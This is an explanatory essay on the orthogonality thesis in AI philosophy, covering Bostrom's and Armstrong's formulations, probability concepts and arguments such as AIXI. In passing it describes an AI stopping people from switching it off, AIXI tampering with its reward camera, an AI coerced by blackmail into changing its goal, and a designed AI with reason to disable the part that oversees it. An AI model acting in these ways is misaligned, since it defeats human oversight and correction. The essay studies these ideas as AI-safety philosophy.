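# Possibility and Likelihood in the Orthogonality Thesis

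## The orthogonality thesis and the question of likelihood

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that, roughly, almost any degree of intelligence could go with almost any goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might therefore care only about something trivial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012, while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. People who make those arguments usually want to know which goals capable systems will probably have, but the thesis, at least on its face, is about which goals such systems could have. It is not obvious how much a claim about possible goals bears on which goals are likely.

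### Bostrom's statement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He restates this thesis as saying that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". He allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay clever for long.

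"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each agent is a pair of coordinates and every pair is allowed. They add that this is only a metaphor, since it is doubtful that either intelligence or goals fit on a single line. Goals clearly have no natural order, since wanting paperclips is neither higher nor lower than wanting world peace. But Bostrom's thesis requires only that an agent's level of intelligence leave its choice of goal open, or nearly so, which doesn't depend on putting goals in order.

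Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", deliberately leaving out whether the ends are worth having. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in the sense the thesis needs. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis at greater length. Armstrong would prefer the word "efficiency" and keeps "intelligence" only because everyone already uses it.

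Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI also needs *general* intelligence, the human kind, and that this includes the ability to step back and ask whether an end is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that crushing the opponent isn't the point of the game. If a superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain) can reconsider ends in this way, why would it never reconsider its final goal?

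Eliezer Yudkowsky responds briefly to these richer definitions of intelligence in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article he wrote with others for the website Arbital. He argues that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, its effect on the world is the same whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. That seems right as a point about words, but it doesn't answer the factual worry behind Müller and Cannon's objection, which is that an agent able to plan on such a scale might in practice also tend to revise its ends. Resolving that worry requires an argument about how minds work, which a definition can't provide.

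A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom says little more about the term than glossing it as "purposes" and contrasting it with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), illustrates the contrast with money, which people want for what it buys. Armstrong speaks of an agent's ultimate objectives. As a rough test for whether a system has goals at all, he asks whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals. The test is useful, but it doesn't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones, because a machine that always ends up rich might want money for its own sake or as a means to something else.

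Bostrom illustrates the thesis with goals far from human concerns. He imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates the decimal places of pi without end. A third maximises the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the region of space and time its actions could affect. The paperclip example is older than the thesis; *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a paper Bostrom published in 2003.

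Even a dull goal can take intelligence to pursue. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi would do better with faster processors, and so with better physics, more energy and some way of stopping people from switching it off. These are all problems about means, and intelligence helps solve them. The intuition behind the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve whatever goal it is given.

### The view it was meant to oppose

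Bostrom argues against the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system would be good because it is intelligent. He considers this anthropomorphism and illustrates it with an example from Yudkowsky. Pulp science-fiction magazines used to have covers showing bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Bostrom thinks people make a similar mistake about wisdom. They associate intellectual development in humans with curiosity, benevolence, humility and a taste for refined culture, and expect the same traits in any mind that develops far enough. He concludes that nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share such values.

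The assumption had serious adherents, including Yudkowsky. In the autobiographical essay *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls being sure, as a young man in the 1990s, that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and that it would be hopeless to explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. A companion essay, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, identifies his unstated premise that "should" was a kind of pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it.

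Armstrong found versions of the same idea in print. András Kornai took as his starting point for machine ethics the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Mark Waser argued that certain moralities are attractors, towards which any AI will drift if it starts with some mild constraints. More recently, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that better performance will bring greater safety.

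Others reject the separation of intelligence from values without claiming that intelligent machines will be benevolent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that evolved intelligence is value-laden throughout, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for organisms, but it may not apply to a machine with no such needs.

Dung defends the thesis but first presents the case against it. On this view, a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, and it would be odd if that didn't include moral reasoning and moral learning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Dung thinks Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

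A single brilliant supporter of a monstrous cause refutes the claim that high intelligence *must* bring good values, but proves very little about whether it *tends* to. Testing for a tendency requires counting cases. Bostrom's conclusion, quoted above, uses the word "necessarily", while Aaronson's observation is about a tendency. A few terms from probability theory help keep the two kinds of claim apart.

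### Possible, probable and independent

It is *possible* for a die to land on six because one of its faces is a six and nothing about the way dice roll rules that face out. This is equally true of a fair die, a crooked die that lands on six half the time, and one that does so once in a million throws. Calling six *probable* is a claim about how likely it is compared with the other outcomes, which requires numbers.

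A *measure* is a rule that assigns a number, called a size, to each set of outcomes. No size can be negative, the empty set has size zero, and the size of a set made up of non-overlapping parts is the sum of the sizes of the parts. Counting faces is a measure, and it gives the set of even faces a size of 3. One could also measure a set of faces by their area in square millimetres, or by the amount of paint on them. All three are valid measures, and which of two sets is larger can depend on the measure used.

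A *probability distribution* is a measure whose total is 1. For a fair die, it gives each face 1/6. For a crooked die, it might give six a probability of 1/2 and each of the other faces 1/10. Both dice have the same possible outcomes but different probabilities. An outcome can also be possible and have probability zero. A spun pointer can stop at any angle on a smooth dial, but if all angles are equally likely, each exact angle has probability zero.

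*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. To get the probability of A given B, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of B:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose someone rolls the fair die out of sight and truthfully reports that the result is even. The probability of a six is now 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. With the crooked die, the same report makes it 1/2 divided by 7/10, or about 0.71, because the starting probabilities were different.

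Two things are *statistically independent* when learning about one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, that is, when P(A | B) equals P(A). Toss a fair coin and then roll a fair die, and the chance of a six is 1/6 whichever way the coin fell. But now change the game. On heads the player rolls the fair die, and on tails the crooked one. The joint probabilities are:

| | Six | Any other face |
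|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All twelve combinations of coin side and die face remain possible, but the coin and the die are no longer independent. The probability of a six is 1/6 after heads and 1/2 after tails, compared with 1/3 for someone who hasn't seen the coin.

Independence doesn't make the outcomes equally likely. If a player flips a coin and, whatever the result, rolls the same die loaded to favour six, the coin gives no information about the roll, but six is still the most likely number.

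### Two questions about the thesis

In the orthogonality thesis, levels of intelligence take the place of the coin and final goals take the place of the die. Bostrom's wording could suggest more than one of these ideas. "Could in principle" expresses possibility, while "orthogonal" and "freely vary" sound more like independence, and in statistics "orthogonal" is sometimes used to mean uncorrelated. Paraphrases of the thesis have the same ambiguity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* first says that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, and then that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. The second claim is weaker, because intelligence could be related to final goals without guaranteeing any particular one.

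Readers also disagree about what the thesis means. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a thesis about theoretical possibility, one about a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and one about the near-total independence of intelligence and goals. Its author ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options that described theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author concedes that some people in the first poll may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". An early comment may also have influenced voters in the second. Even so, this is a lot of disagreement about a claim that can be stated in two sentences. The first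 question is therefore whether the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, or whether its wording also implies something about how likely those combinations are.

The second question is what must be added to the thesis before it supports any conclusion about which goals capable systems are likely to have. This matters to anyone who wants to use the thesis in a forecast. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic" on the grounds that it assumes the orthogonality thesis. That is a judgement about likelihood, and so is the opposing conclusion that a superintelligence would probably have goals that are disastrous for human beings. Such judgements are harder to make about final goals than about a die, which has six known faces and can be thrown a few hundred times to check whether it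 is weighted. There is no agreed list of possible final goals, and no sample of superintelligences in which to count them.

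## What "could in principle" and "more or less any" commit the thesis to

Bostrom hedges his main sentence in two ways. "Could in principle" limits the kind of possibility he means, and "more or less any" allows for exceptions. Other people often omit these hedges. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) quotes from Müller and Cannon an argument for existential risk whose second premise is "Any level of intelligence can go with any goals." This claim is stronger than Bostrom's, but how much stronger depends on what his hedges mean.

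### Three grades of possibility

A thing is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction, and *physically possible* if the laws of nature also allow it. People could build only some of what is physically possible, because they are also limited by their knowledge, materials and time. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, is logically but not physically possible, because the definition is consistent but no computer could carry out the calculations. A mind that could run on ordinary matter is physically possible even if nobody ever works out how to make it.

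Bostrom's wording points to logical possibility. He writes that each point on his graph represents "a logically possible artificial agent", apart from some "weak constraints". In a footnote, he says the thesis implies that "most any combination of final goal and intelligence level is logically ...". He adds that it might not be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who knew how to build one. So someone could accept the thesis and still think nobody will ever manage to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

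Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom does claim that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that this already asserts "a fairly strong relationship" between intelligence and motivation. That doesn't quite follow, because if simple goals are easier to install at every level of intelligence, we may still be unable to infer a machine's goal from its intelligence. But Bostrom's remark is a separate claim about engineering, and the thesis doesn't support it.

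Armstrong distinguishes the grades of possibility more explicitly. He considers whether an agent with a given goal can exist in theory, and whether it could exist in the actual world, even if no one could make it. He then asks whether "we could build such an agent", supposing that people can build AI at all. He concedes that his arguments don't "prove" the thesis for agents people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

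Logical possibility is not enough for people who use the thesis to argue about risk, because a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser that required infinite computing power would be no danger to anyone. They need at least physical possibility, and usually practical possibility. Even practical possibility doesn't settle what people will build. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) restates Bostrom's thesis as a claim about what "can exist" and then warns against expecting everything that is possible. For example, a species that works towards its own extinction is possible, but natural selection is unlikely to produce one.

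### The exceptions

Bostrom names three exceptions. First, a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. Second, a goal may need to be "functionally integrated" with the way an agent makes decisions before the agent really *has* it, and this integration takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a machine does not have world peace as a goal if the description of it sits in a file that no planning routine opens. The third exception is the urgent wish to be stupid, which Bostrom raises for minds that can modify themselves.

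This last case is odd because the only problem is that the agent's intelligence may not last. If the thesis is only about which agents can exist at a given moment, an intelligent agent that wants to be stupid is no exception to it. Armstrong takes the thesis to be about "possible states" and declines to argue that intelligence and goals can vary freely in "any dynamical sense". He still excludes the wish to be stupid, partly because it is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent.

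Bostrom reworded the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014). *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, notes that the book no longer calls the constraints "weak" and now uses the point about integration to help explain the limit on unintelligent systems. Bostrom still insists that the qualifications must not obscure "the basic point about the independence of intelligence and motivation", but the post argues that, strictly speaking, they defeat that point.

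Armstrong says the thesis "taken literally, is false", and he excludes two classes of goal from it. The first is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. These include indirect cases, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient, and a mathematical case, in which the agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. (A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true statement that a given system of reasoning cannot prove, so each gain in intelligence changes which statement the agent has to prove.) *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) treats self-referential contradictions as one of four challenges to the wider theory that includes the thesis.

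The other class consists of goals too complex for the agent to use. Armstrong's examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, and one that the agent needs twenty years to check. He therefore restricts his thesis to the claim that high-intelligence agents can exist with "more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of feasible complexity and "do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence".

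Armstrong leaves out low levels of intelligence because, he says, it is always possible to make an agent stupider. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's first exception, since a machine that loses enough capacity will eventually be unable to store its goal. But the omission does not affect arguments about superintelligence, which concern only high levels of intelligence.

Yudkowsky makes a further exception for goals that specify how the agent must think as well as what it must achieve. His example is a goal of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. It is less clear whether the thesis should cover goals that nobody could achieve. Yudkowsky's version covers goals only to the extent that they are tractable, so it does not imply that an agent could competently pursue the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong is willing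 to include logically impossible goals, arguing that an intelligent agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic.

Geraschenko (2016), commenting on Arbital, tests the thesis against two kinds of agent. One has the goal of maximising phlogiston, a substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off. The other has circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He suspects that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of the thesis and then use a "useful-but-implausible" one. The thesis seems able to accommodate the phlogiston maximiser, since an agent can look for something that doesn't exist. Circular preferences are harder to accommodate, because an agent with them may have no best outcome to plan for.

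### A list or a proportion

"More or less any goal" could mean "any goal except the ones on this list" or "nearly all goals". Many readers take it the second way. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), writes that "almost any" degree of intelligence is compatible with "almost any" set of goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, take the phrase to indicate what "we should typically expect to be possible". Bostrom's own text supports both readings, since he names particular exceptions but also writes "most any combination" in the footnote. Armstrong keeps "more or less any" even after removing the two troublesome classes, which suggests that he means the phrase to allow for exceptions beyond those classes.

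The two readings differ over what would refute the thesis. If the hedge is a list of exceptions, the thesis fails if there is even one goal outside the list that no intelligent agent could have. If it is a claim about proportion, such goals refute the thesis only if they make up more than a small share of all goals. The proportion reading therefore needs a way to measure shares of goals, even though it is still only about what is possible. This measure doesn't have to be a probability distribution. Someone could hold that 99 per cent of goals are compatible with high intelligence and have no view about which goals agents will actually have.

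Opponents of the thesis have the same problem. Armstrong describes the rival view, convergence, as the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. A commenter on his online draft asked what the set was small relative to.

The simplest way to measure a set of goals is to count them, and the thesis does badly by that measure. Suppose an agent has *n* bits of memory for storing its final goal. Each bit has two settings, so the memory can hold at most 2ⁿ different goals, or 1,024 if *n* is ten. But someone could describe infinitely many goals, such as making exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on. However large *n* is, infinitely many goals won't fit. This remains true if the rest of the machine helps interpret the stored goal, because a machine with *N* bits in total can run at most 2ᴺ different programs, and those programs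 can have at most 2ᴺ goals between them.

Lincoln Cannon (not Müller's co-author) made the objection informally in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012). He wrote that for any given agent there are "innumerable purposes beyond its capacity", and he didn't consider this a weak constraint. In a later post, *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015), he proposed that simple minds can have only simple goals, while complex minds can have simple or complex ones. He described the regions of possible and impossible combinations as "congruent", each taking up half the chart.

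But the half depends on how one draws the chart. For example, we can number the goals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assume that an agent with *n* bits of memory can hold the first 2ⁿ of them. We can then compare memories of one to ten bits with the first 1,024 goals. If we group the goals by how many bits they need, 55 of the 100 combinations of memory size and goal size are possible, which is close to Cannon's half. If we count each goal separately, only 2,046 of the 10,240 pairs are possible, or about 20 per cent. With memories of up to 100 bits, the grouped figure is still about half, but the separate count falls to about 2 per cent. Both figures describe the same agents, and neither is the true proportion of possible pairs.

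### Changing the order of "every" and "some"

Cannon's objection is correct about each agent, but the thesis requires only that each goal fit some agent at each level of intelligence. Every agent may lack room for infinitely many goals even if every goal that someone could describe fits some agent, just as every suitcase is too small for something even if every object fits in some suitcase. Extra storage need not make an agent any better at planning, so an agent could have room for a longer goal without being more intelligent. There must be some limit to this, because a goal that takes twenty years to read would ruin the planning of any agent that had to consult it.

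Armstrong's restriction to feasible goals deals with the counting problem. If the limit is a million bits, enough for about twenty thousand words of plain text, there are finitely many goals within it, and any agent that can spare a million bits for its goal has room for any one of them. Sand-counting and paperclips fit easily. But the limit has to be the same for all agents. Armstrong rules out goals whose complexity becomes "crippling for the agent". If that means a separate limit for each agent, the restricted thesis comes close to saying that agents can have the goals they are able to have.

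Another commenter on the draft suggested that Armstrong was really defending an "Upscalability thesis", which says that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. For memory, this means that a goal needing *k* bits fits in any memory of *k* bits or more, although no single memory size is enough for every goal. The claim doesn't require a measure or an overall limit on complexity.

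The same commenter noticed a problem that this does not solve. If there are infinitely many possible world states and any ranking of them counts as a goal, there are uncountably many goals. Most of them have no finite description and could not be stored in any finite machine, so the thesis has to start from goals that someone could describe.

Getting the order wrong can also make the thesis look like a claim about engineering. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the idea that an AI's goals and its core intelligence can be "cleanly factored apart", as if one machine could take any goal. A commenter objects that the familiar thesis is that for any goal, some possible AI will try to carry it out, and this could be a different machine each time. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI. Its design allows only goals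 about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework for the goal of creating huge diamonds. This doesn't refute the thesis if some other design can have that goal.

### Any environment, or some environment

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström find a further ambiguity in "can freely vary". On what they call the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment. On the weak version, more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. (Their strong version has nothing to do with the claim called strong orthogonality on Arbital, which is about difficulty.)

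Häggström illustrates the difference with a story. A paperclip maximiser is captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's code. If the maximiser changes its final goal to ecosystem preservation, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, which is partly meant to make agents immune to such blackmail. Other agents that want paperclips and are clever enough to see the force of the offer don't keep that goal for long in this environment, though they could in a universe with no rivals.

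One coerced paperclip maximiser does not refute even the strong version, because that version covers only "more or less any" goal. Refuting it would take an environment in which a great many goals fail. Miller and colleagues describe such an environment, in which comparable AIs compete fiercely. They argue that under "certain plausible conditions" an AI there would give up almost all of its original goal for one suited to survival. The title of their January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, doesn't specify a version, but they already say in the text that such examples count against the strong version and not the weak one. They added "Strong" to the title when the paper was published that December. The narrower target is right, because a combination "could in principle" exist if even one environment suits it.

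In the table below, *P(i, g)* means that an agent with intelligence level *i* and final goal *g* can exist, and *C(i, g, e)* means that *i* and *g* are compatible in environment *e*. ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". For simplicity, the last two rows leave out "more or less".

| Reading | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | ∀i ∀g P(i, g) | Every level of intelligence can go with every goal. |
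| List | ∀(i, g) not in E: P(i, g) | Every pair is possible except those on a list E. |
| Proportion | ∀i: the set of g without P(i, g) has size at most ε | At every level, the impossible goals are a small share of all goals, by some chosen measure. |
| Restricted | ∀g in F, ∀i ≥ h: P(i, g) | Every goal in a set F of feasible goals that don't refer to the agent's intelligence can go with every level from h upwards. |
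| Threshold | ∀g ∃h ∀i ≥ h: P(i, g) | Each goal has some level from which upwards it is always possible. |
| Any environment | ∀e ∀i ∀g C(i, g, e) | Every pair is compatible in every environment. |
| Some environment | ∀i ∀g ∃e C(i, g, e) | Every pair is compatible in at least one environment. |

The unrestricted reading is false if even one of the exceptions is genuine. The threshold reading is probably the easiest to defend, if it excludes goals that nobody could describe and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. It covers the goals that people in this debate worry about, and it needs no measure over goals. But it contains no claim about proportions, so anyone who adopts it can no longer say "nearly all goals".

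### What the right angle suggests

Engineers call two settings "orthogonal" when any value of one works with any value of the other, like the volume and the station on a radio. Statisticians often use the word to mean zero correlation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* cites two threads on a statistics question site where the word has this meaning in by far the most popular comments.

Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes can suggest either that every combination is possible or that the two are uncorrelated. Perpendicular axes don't imply the second, since almost every scatter plot has them, including one of people's heights against their shoe sizes, which are strongly correlated. The axes leave room for every combination, and the data determine whether the points form a cloud or a line.

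The coin-and-die game showed that two traits can combine freely and still be correlated. They can also be uncorrelated without combining freely. Suppose agents come in three equally common levels of intelligence, scored −1, 0 and 1, and an agent's goal scores 1 if it resembles human goals and 0 if it doesn't. If every agent at the top and bottom levels has human-like goals, and no agent in the middle does, the correlation is exactly zero. But half of the six combinations never occur, and anyone who knows an agent's intelligence can tell whether its goals are human-like. Calculating a correlation also requires a score for goals, and the post on the 2.5 theses points out that someone must first choose a standard for scoring them.

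In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables", in a passage that Sarma and Hay quote at length in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016). He then explains that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, so he seems to mean that every combination is possible, not that the two are statistically independent. Sarma and Hay comment that this is "not a free orthogonality", because an agent's goal affects which abilities it needs. For example, a program that picks out a family's most memorable photographs needs computer vision, not computer algebra. This links goals to kinds of ability, so it doesn't count against a thesis about overall levels of intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes the thesis much more strongly, as "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, but explains it only as the claim that an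 intelligent agent could pursue any goal "in theory".

Some rival views that borrow Bostrom's geometric language don't contradict him. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, formulates a "Diagonality Thesis", based on the philosopher Nick Land's talk of a diagonal, on which final goals "tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases". This tendency is incompatible with statistical independence, but it allows exceptions, so every combination on Bostrom's graph could still be possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly defends a claim about agents that "arise, persist, self-improve, and compete", which may be a small and unusual selection of possible agents. One commenter on Armstrong's draft accepted that almost any goal could in principle go with almost any degree of intelligence, but expected the two to be "highly correlated in some complex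 fashion" in practice, which Armstrong's restricted thesis doesn't rule out.

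## What the arguments for the thesis show

To show that a goal is compatible with high intelligence, it is enough to describe one possible agent that has both. Most arguments for the thesis do this with a method that works for any goal. The resulting agents vary in how realistic they are, from an ideal learner that no computer could run to a copy of a human brain. Bostrom's appeal to the philosopher David Hume only aims to remove an objection.

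### Hume and motivating beliefs

The motivating belief objection, as Danaher calls it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, assumes that certain beliefs motivate anyone who holds them. For example, perhaps nobody can really believe that cruelty is wrong without wanting, at least a little, to avoid it. A very intelligent agent would presumably acquire more true beliefs than a less intelligent one, including the motivating ones, and so would have the motives that come with them. Danaher thinks the objection is particularly powerful when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover.

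Hume thought that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If so, a machine could learn everything about right and wrong and still want only paperclips. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. Or high intelligence might not require the beliefs that motivate action. Or it might be possible to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

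Danaher expects a staunch moral realist to reject the first reply because moral beliefs are the ones most likely to be overriding. He finds the second reply harder to defeat. Developers would presumably want their systems to have true beliefs, but Bostrom only needs it to be possible for an agent to be very good at getting what it wants while missing the motivating truths. Danaher finds it hard to imagine the kind of system described in the third reply, but he supposes it is possible.

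*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Bostrom's replies only describe views that would support the thesis, and that one could reasonably think these views false. This is correct. Bostrom has shown that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong, but not that it is true. At most, his replies defend the logical possibility of an intelligent agent with strange goals.

The arguments for the thesis also don't show how likely any goal is. Even if Hume was right, intelligent agents might nearly all have the same desires. Almost all mammals dislike pain, for example, which is compatible with Hume's theory. Danaher recommends proceeding "as if" the thesis were true, because the philosophical questions are unsettled and the risks are large. This is a sensible precaution, but not an estimate of how likely any goal is.

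### An ideal agent with a replaceable reward

Armstrong's first positive argument uses AIXI, the idealised learner. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know how its actions affect what it receives, so it considers every computable hypothesis about this and gives more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses the policy π (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest value of

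$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, V_\nu(\pi)$$

where ν stands for a hypothesis, w_ν for its weight, and V_ν(π) for the total reward that π would earn on average if ν were true.

AIXI follows the same procedure whatever the reward is for. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, which gives a reward when the goal is met. AIXI would become superb at making paperclips with one signal and at curing diseases with another.

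Armstrong calls AIXI "the theoretically best agent there is", which is a little too strong. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all the hypotheses, but other agents can beat it in particular environments. Its performance also depends on how the hypotheses are weighted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights under which AIXI strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever, so it may never try anything better. But Armstrong's argument can still hold, since he needs only one sensible set of weights that works with every reward signal.

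It is less clear that AIXI really has the goals Armstrong wants to give it. In his 2012 draft, he wrote that AIXI could be given any utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that AIXI can maximise only "a sensory reward channel". An AIXI that gets its reward from a camera pointed at a heap of paperclips wants the reward, and would tamper with the camera if that got it more. In the published paper, Armstrong refers to reward signals instead, which corrects the description of AIXI but leaves paperclips as a means to reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly addresses this problem by extending AIXI to any continuous utility function and proving that an optimal policy exists. This greatly widens the choice of goals, but a goal about what the agent observes would still not be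 a goal about paperclips that nobody observes.

These arguments all concern logical possibility. A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital article thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was that it probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, and added that this argument does not cover agents that must use their resources efficiently.

AIXI contains a probability distribution that covers reward functions, with simpler ones more likely. These probabilities represent AIXI's own uncertainty about what will earn it a reward. They are not a measure over goals, because they don't describe how often anyone would build an agent with a given reward.

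Armstrong points out that orthogonality would also be trivial for a more ordinary machine if its programmers wrote the utility function as a separate component, since they could replace that function with another. He doesn't rely on this argument, because neural networks and human brains have no such component.

### The unlimited designer

To get from AIXI to machines that could exist in our universe, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited computing power and some goal G, which has to design and train a realistic AI that will achieve G. If it succeeds, then a realistic, highly intelligent AI with goal G is possible. It doesn't matter that the designer could never exist, because whether a design works doesn't depend on who made it.

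But the thought experiment assumes that the designer would succeed, which is the point in dispute. Someone who doubts the thesis will say that no efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G, in which case even an unlimited designer would search for one and fail.

Armstrong's better argument is that a doubter has to deny a great deal. If no efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G, then neither evolution nor any pattern of reinforcement learning could produce one that does. A human society with enormous resources and a million years to build one would also fail. Armstrong also treats a society as a kind of algorithm, so he thinks a doubter must say that a rich and highly motivated society couldn't achieve G either. He says this runs counter to "everything we know about human nature".

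For a goal like making paperclips, that argument is persuasive. People clearly could make a huge number of paperclips if they tried. Their reasons matter, though, because a society that made paperclips only to placate some powerful being would have survival as its final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the more general doubt that an undiscovered law could link intelligence to motivation. Such a law sounds far-fetched, but the law of gravity would have too if someone had guessed at it long before its discovery.

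If the argument works, it establishes physical possibility, since the resulting machine has to run in our world. It gives no reason to think G is likely, because Armstrong stipulates the designer's goal and the same argument could be made for any other goal.

### Human motives

Armstrong's next argument is that if even one human being has ever had a certain goal, and if people can build human-level AI at all, then they can build one with a similar goal. The clearest case is a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain. The range of possible goals is wide, since human beings include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If human-level AI is practical, the argument shows that AIs with such goals are practically possible too, but it doesn't directly cover anything more intelligent than a person.

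It also covers fewer final goals than the list suggests. A firefighter may want to save lives or just to earn a living, and Armstrong himself thinks that people's instrumental goals are far more varied than their final ones. He therefore looks for ways to turn instrumental goals into final ones. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, so Armstrong proposes a machine with two parts that play the victim and the gunman. The first is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. The second measures the AI's progress towards the chosen goal and punishes or erases it if it falls short.

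The machine would then work towards anything the first part could measure. It is debatable whether this would be the machine's final goal, since the clever part would have a strong reason to disable the part with the gun. Armstrong suggests that the clever part, if it were humanlike, might come to adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. His other proposals include introducing random changes into a program and building an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent. He concludes that people could "nearly certainly" give a human-level AI any goal that human beings can understand.

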